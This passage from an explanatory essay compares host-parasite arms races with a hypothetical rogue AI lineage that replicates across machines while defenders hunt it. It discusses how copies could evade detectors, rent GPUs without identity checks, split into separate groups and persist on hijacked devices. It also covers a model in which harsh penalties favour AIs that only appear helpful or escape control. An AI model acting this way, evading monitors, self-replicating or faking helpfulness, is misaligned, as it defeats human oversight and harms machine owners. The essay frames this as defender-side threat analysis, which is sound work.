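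If defenders then switched off the old detector, A could come back. They can prevent this by running both detectors. Parasites often can't keep an old adaptation while adding a new one, because adapting to one type of host tends to make them worse at infecting others.

### Water fleas from the mud

Researchers can tell the two patterns apart by exposing hosts to parasites from other times. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues did this in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), using mud from a Belgian pond where water fleas live alongside a bacterium that stops them reproducing. Flea eggs and bacterial spores lie dormant in the mud, and each two-centimetre layer covers two to four years. The researchers hatched fleas from each layer and exposed them to bacteria from the same layer, the older layer below and the newer layer above.

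Bacteria from the fleas' own time infected 65 per cent of them on average, compared with 55 per cent for older bacteria and 57 per cent for newer ones. The bacteria seem to have adapted to whichever fleas were common, then lost that advantage within a few years as the fleas changed. In an arms race, the newer bacteria should have infected the most. Over the two or three decades recorded in the mud, the bacteria became no better at infecting the fleas of their own time. The evidence is fairly weak, because the pattern was clear when the researchers used three bacterial samples per layer but not in a second experiment that used one per layer.

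The pattern also suggests that the parasites were adapting faster than their hosts. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (2008), calculated that it should appear only if parasites closely follow changes in their hosts, which requires stronger selection, shorter generations or more variation among the parasites. They contrast the pond with a laboratory experiment on bacteria and a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), in which newer phages infected more bacteria and older ones fewer, as an arms race predicts.

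Defenders who kept dated samples of a rogue lineage could test their detectors against older and newer copies in the same way. They would need a long series of samples, because Gandon and colleagues show that the two patterns look alike over short intervals.

### The faster side did not win

Kashiwagi and Yomo (2011), in *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ*, measured how fast *E. coli* and a phage each changed in an arms race. They grew the two together for 54 days, about 164 generations of each. For comparison, they gave other phages a fresh supply of the original bacteria every day, so those phages never faced an evolving opponent.

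Phages facing evolving bacteria accumulated 7.5 mutations on average, or one every 22 generations. This was 3.4 times the rate in the comparison group. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes a similar acceleration in a different phage. The bacteria acquired only two mutations, one every 82 generations. The table shows the factor by which the phage multiplied in a single culture, calculated from one of Kashiwagi and Yomo's two lines.

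| | On the original bacteria | On bacteria from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original phage | about 20,000 | 2.4 |
| Phage from the end | about 3,200 | 11 |

Adaptation helped the phage, since the evolved phage multiplied 11-fold on the final bacteria and the original only 2.4-fold. But at the start, the phage had multiplied 20,000-fold. The bacteria gained far more from two mutations than the phage did from seven or eight, because they had become hard to infect. In three hours, the original phage infected nearly all of the original bacteria but fewer than one in 1,000 of the evolved ones.

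Mutation counts were a poor guide to progress in Lenski's bacteria, and in this experiment judging by them would have meant picking the wrong winner. The phage was still multiplying when the experiment ended, though.

### The rabbit and the fox

In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that some arms races should be unequal because the side with more to lose from an encounter is under stronger selection to win it. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses only loses its dinner, so selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits than on foxes. This is called the life-dinner asymmetry.

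A rogue AI copy is in the rabbit's position because it leaves no more successors once defenders catch it. The owner of an infected television box, by contrast, loses very little. If the box uses an extra ten watts all year, the electricity costs about 18 dollars at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the owner may never notice.

The strength of selection depends on how much extra speed improves an animal's chances of reproducing, not just on the stakes of a single chase. Suppose foxes succeed in one chase in ten, and a typical rabbit has to survive two chases before it breeds. A faster rabbit that is caught in 9 per cent of chases is only 2 per cent more likely than a typical one to survive both. A faster fox that succeeds in 11 per cent of chases eats 10 per cent more. If food limits how many cubs foxes can raise, selection for speed is stronger on the foxes.

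Capture always ends an AI copy, but it selects strongly for evasion only when defenders catch most copies. If defenders catch 10 per cent of new copies, a variant that cuts its own risk of capture to 9 per cent leaves only 1.1 per cent more successors than the others. If they catch 90 per cent, a variant that cuts its risk to 89 per cent leaves 10 per cent more.

Prey that can kill their predators are another exception. Some North American newts are extremely poisonous, and garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to the poison. A snake that eats a newt too poisonous for it may die, so selection on the two sides is more equal. Brockhurst and colleagues mention places where the newts' poison and the snakes' resistance no longer match, which may mean that the race has eased there.

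A destructive AI lineage would resemble the newts because it would give defenders much more to lose. One that did little visible damage might provoke less effort and last longer. It is hard to predict whether selection would make a lineage less harmful, because the two experiments had opposite results. Kashiwagi and Yomo's phage became less deadly to the original bacteria, while the pond bacteria did more damage to their hosts over time.

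### Rare enemies

Dawkins and Krebs also described the rare-enemy effect, in which selection to avoid an enemy is weak because few individuals ever meet it. Anglerfish, for example, attract small fish with a lure that looks like food. A fish that avoided everything resembling the lure would miss many real meals to escape a predator it might never meet.

A young AI lineage would be a rare enemy for most people. If 1,000 copies are spread across ten million suitable machines, each machine has a one in 10,000 chance of hosting a copy. If an infection costs its owner 1,000 dollars, the expected loss is ten cents, which justifies almost no effort. A security company that protects a million of these machines can expect 100 infections and losses of 100,000 dollars, enough to pay somebody to work on the problem. Defenders can therefore overcome the rare-enemy effect if one organisation acts for many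 owners, which is common for company computers but not for television boxes.

The effect can also help defenders. Suppose a control stops every ordinary copy but runs on only 1 per cent of machines. A variant that evades it has an advantage of about 1 per cent per generation. At the worm's pace, the variant would take 2.6 years to grow from one copy in 1,000 to half the lineage. If the control ran on half of all machines, this would take only 14 days. A little-used control lasts longer, though it removes few copies. But if copies shared what they learned, the evasion could spread much faster.

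### Could people shut a lineage down?

A fox population needs many generations of selection to become faster, but people can assign ten times as many analysts to a problem within weeks if it looks serious enough. However, participants in an online debate about AI safety disagree on whether even a concerted effort could shut down a population of rogue agents.

Those who expect a shutdown to be difficult argue that graphics processors are scattered around the world and that few sellers check who uses them. One participant had recently rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. A rogue AI population could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgencies completely.

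Others reply that a larger population doing more work is easier to detect. They think it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing. Rogue agents would also have far less hardware than AI companies. Governments that could agree to slow AI development could presumably agree to restrict rogue agents too, although some participants think cutting them off completely would be harder.

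The disagreement is mostly about whether the last few agents could be shut down. Even those who doubt that they could be think that the world could keep rogue agents away from most processors, and that the agents' position would worsen as controls on new hardware tightened. The history of Conficker, which defenders contained but never fully removed, fits this view. The argument about payments is weaker than it looks, because blocking payments would affect only agents that buy or rent their computing, not copies on hijacked television boxes.

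The size of the model would also matter. One participant estimated that the compressed weights of a very large model might take up five terabytes and need 8 to 12 servers with eight processors each. A lineage with 17,000 processors, the generous upper limit suggested earlier, could then run only about 180 to 270 copies. These would be more capable than copies of a small model, but such a small population would produce few variants by chance, and defenders would have far fewer copies to find.

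### Twenty-five to 120 AI generations

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a companion to their paper on directed adaptation, model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. An AI can spend some of its resources helping people or use them all to replicate. Occasionally a failure hits every AI in a lineage at once, and people restore some of them. If people mostly restore the helpful ones, helping insures an AI against these failures, and selection can favour it even though it leaves fewer resources for replication.

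In one example, failures occur in 2 per cent of AI generations, helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources, and people always recognise which AIs have helped. Selection then favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of members help. That share falls to zero once the lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide. People would have no reason to restore a rogue lineage, so its members would have no such incentive to help.

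Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation. If a cycle takes three months to a year, 25 to 120 of them fit into a human generation. At the worm's pace, 6,600 to 8,000 would fit.

A higher ratio has two opposite effects in the model. If people restore AIs regardless of behaviour, helpful lineages lose ground in every AI generation, so a higher ratio makes them lose more per human generation. But it also means more AI failures in each human lifetime, which favours people who can manage without AI, and these are the people able to restrict harmful AIs. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to both effects. The middle column uses a 5 per cent disadvantage for helping, and the last column uses a failure rate of one AI generation in 500.

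| AI generations per human generation | Helpful AIs relative to selfish ones after one human generation (start = 100) | Share of people who can manage without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28 | 16% |
| 50 | 8 | 32% |
| 120 | 0.2 | 71% |

In the example behind the last column, restrictions favour helpful AIs only if at least 40 per cent of people can manage without AI, and reaching that share takes 64 AI generations per human generation. In the model, people inherit this independence, but a company or government could decide to maintain it within a year. The number of AI generations per countermeasure cycle is therefore a better guide to a contest with a rogue lineage than the number per human generation.

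Selection can be slow even when AI generations are much shorter than human ones. In simulations with 50 AI generations per human generation, AI populations typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to get close to the behaviour that selection favoured.

Chance can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran one scenario 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of runs, within ten human generations, selection came to favour AIs that helped humans enough to keep the human population growing. Early failures made this more likely because they held back the AI population while the human population grew and became able to restore more AIs. Humans did well in a run with five failures in the first human generation, but declined towards extinction in a run with only one failure in that generation.

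The model assumes that selfish AIs harm people, but nobody has measured how much, so these results are not forecasts. When Lo and Zhao drew values at random from broad ranges, selection favoured enough help in 2.4 per cent of cases. Replacing four of the ranges together with more favourable ones raised this to 99.7 per cent.

Their model also shows how harsher control can backfire. Suppose people restrict the replication of AIs they judge to be selfish, but misjudge one in ten. Helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, only appearing to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. Helpful AIs then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that, mistaken penalties on helpful AIs make it better to only appear helpful. If escaping reduced growth less than appearing to help, harsh penalties would instead favour AIs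 that escape human control and start rogue lineages.

### How such races end

Some races end early because one side makes a change that the other cannot match. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that early laboratory contests between bacteria and phages stopped after at most one and a half rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation, when the bacteria had resistance that the phage could not overcome. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* reports a more recent experiment in which only one kind of bacterium coexisted with its phage. A rogue lineage is most likely to die out this way if it is still small, defenders can reach every machine it uses, and all its copies depend on something that defenders can remove, such as one company's model.

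A stalemate is more likely when each side can keep countering the other. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) suggests that escalation usually turns into fluctuation, because resisting every parasite or infecting every host reduces fitness. Resources affect how soon this happens. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a bacterium and phage that escalate in rich laboratory medium but fluctuate in soil, where resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues likewise found less fluctuation when nutrients were plentiful (*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, 2014). An AI lineage and its defenders might escalate for longer than bacteria and phages do, since both can keep their old methods while giving up almost nothing.

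Escalation can also become too expensive for one side, as it did for FireEye when it was blocking the Srizbi botnet. Nobody can decide to stop a lineage from within, so it fails only when evasion slows replication so much that each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average. A copy that lasts 14 days and needs 33 hours per successor could slow down about tenfold before failing to replace itself. A copy on television boxes that lasts 122 days and needs 30 days per successor could slow down only about fourfold. Defenders are most tempted to give up when cleaning a machine costs more than the infection does. For example, a support call might easily cost more than an infection that uses 18 dollars' worth of electricity.

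Defenders may also end up tolerating a small population without deciding to. Suppose each copy would produce 1.5 successors if undisturbed, and defenders work harder as the lineage grows, catching a share of new copies equal to N/(N + 20,000), where N is the number of copies. The lineage then settles at 10,000 copies, where defenders catch a third of new ones and each copy produces one surviving successor on average. If defenders responded twice as strongly, catching N/(N + 10,000), the lineage would still settle at 5,000 copies.

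To eliminate the lineage, defenders have to keep up their effort as the number of copies falls. If they caught half of all new copies regardless of how many remained, 10,000 copies would take 32 generations, or 44 days at the worm's pace, to fall to about one. They would spend the last 11 days hunting for fewer than ten copies, when the expense would be hardest to justify.
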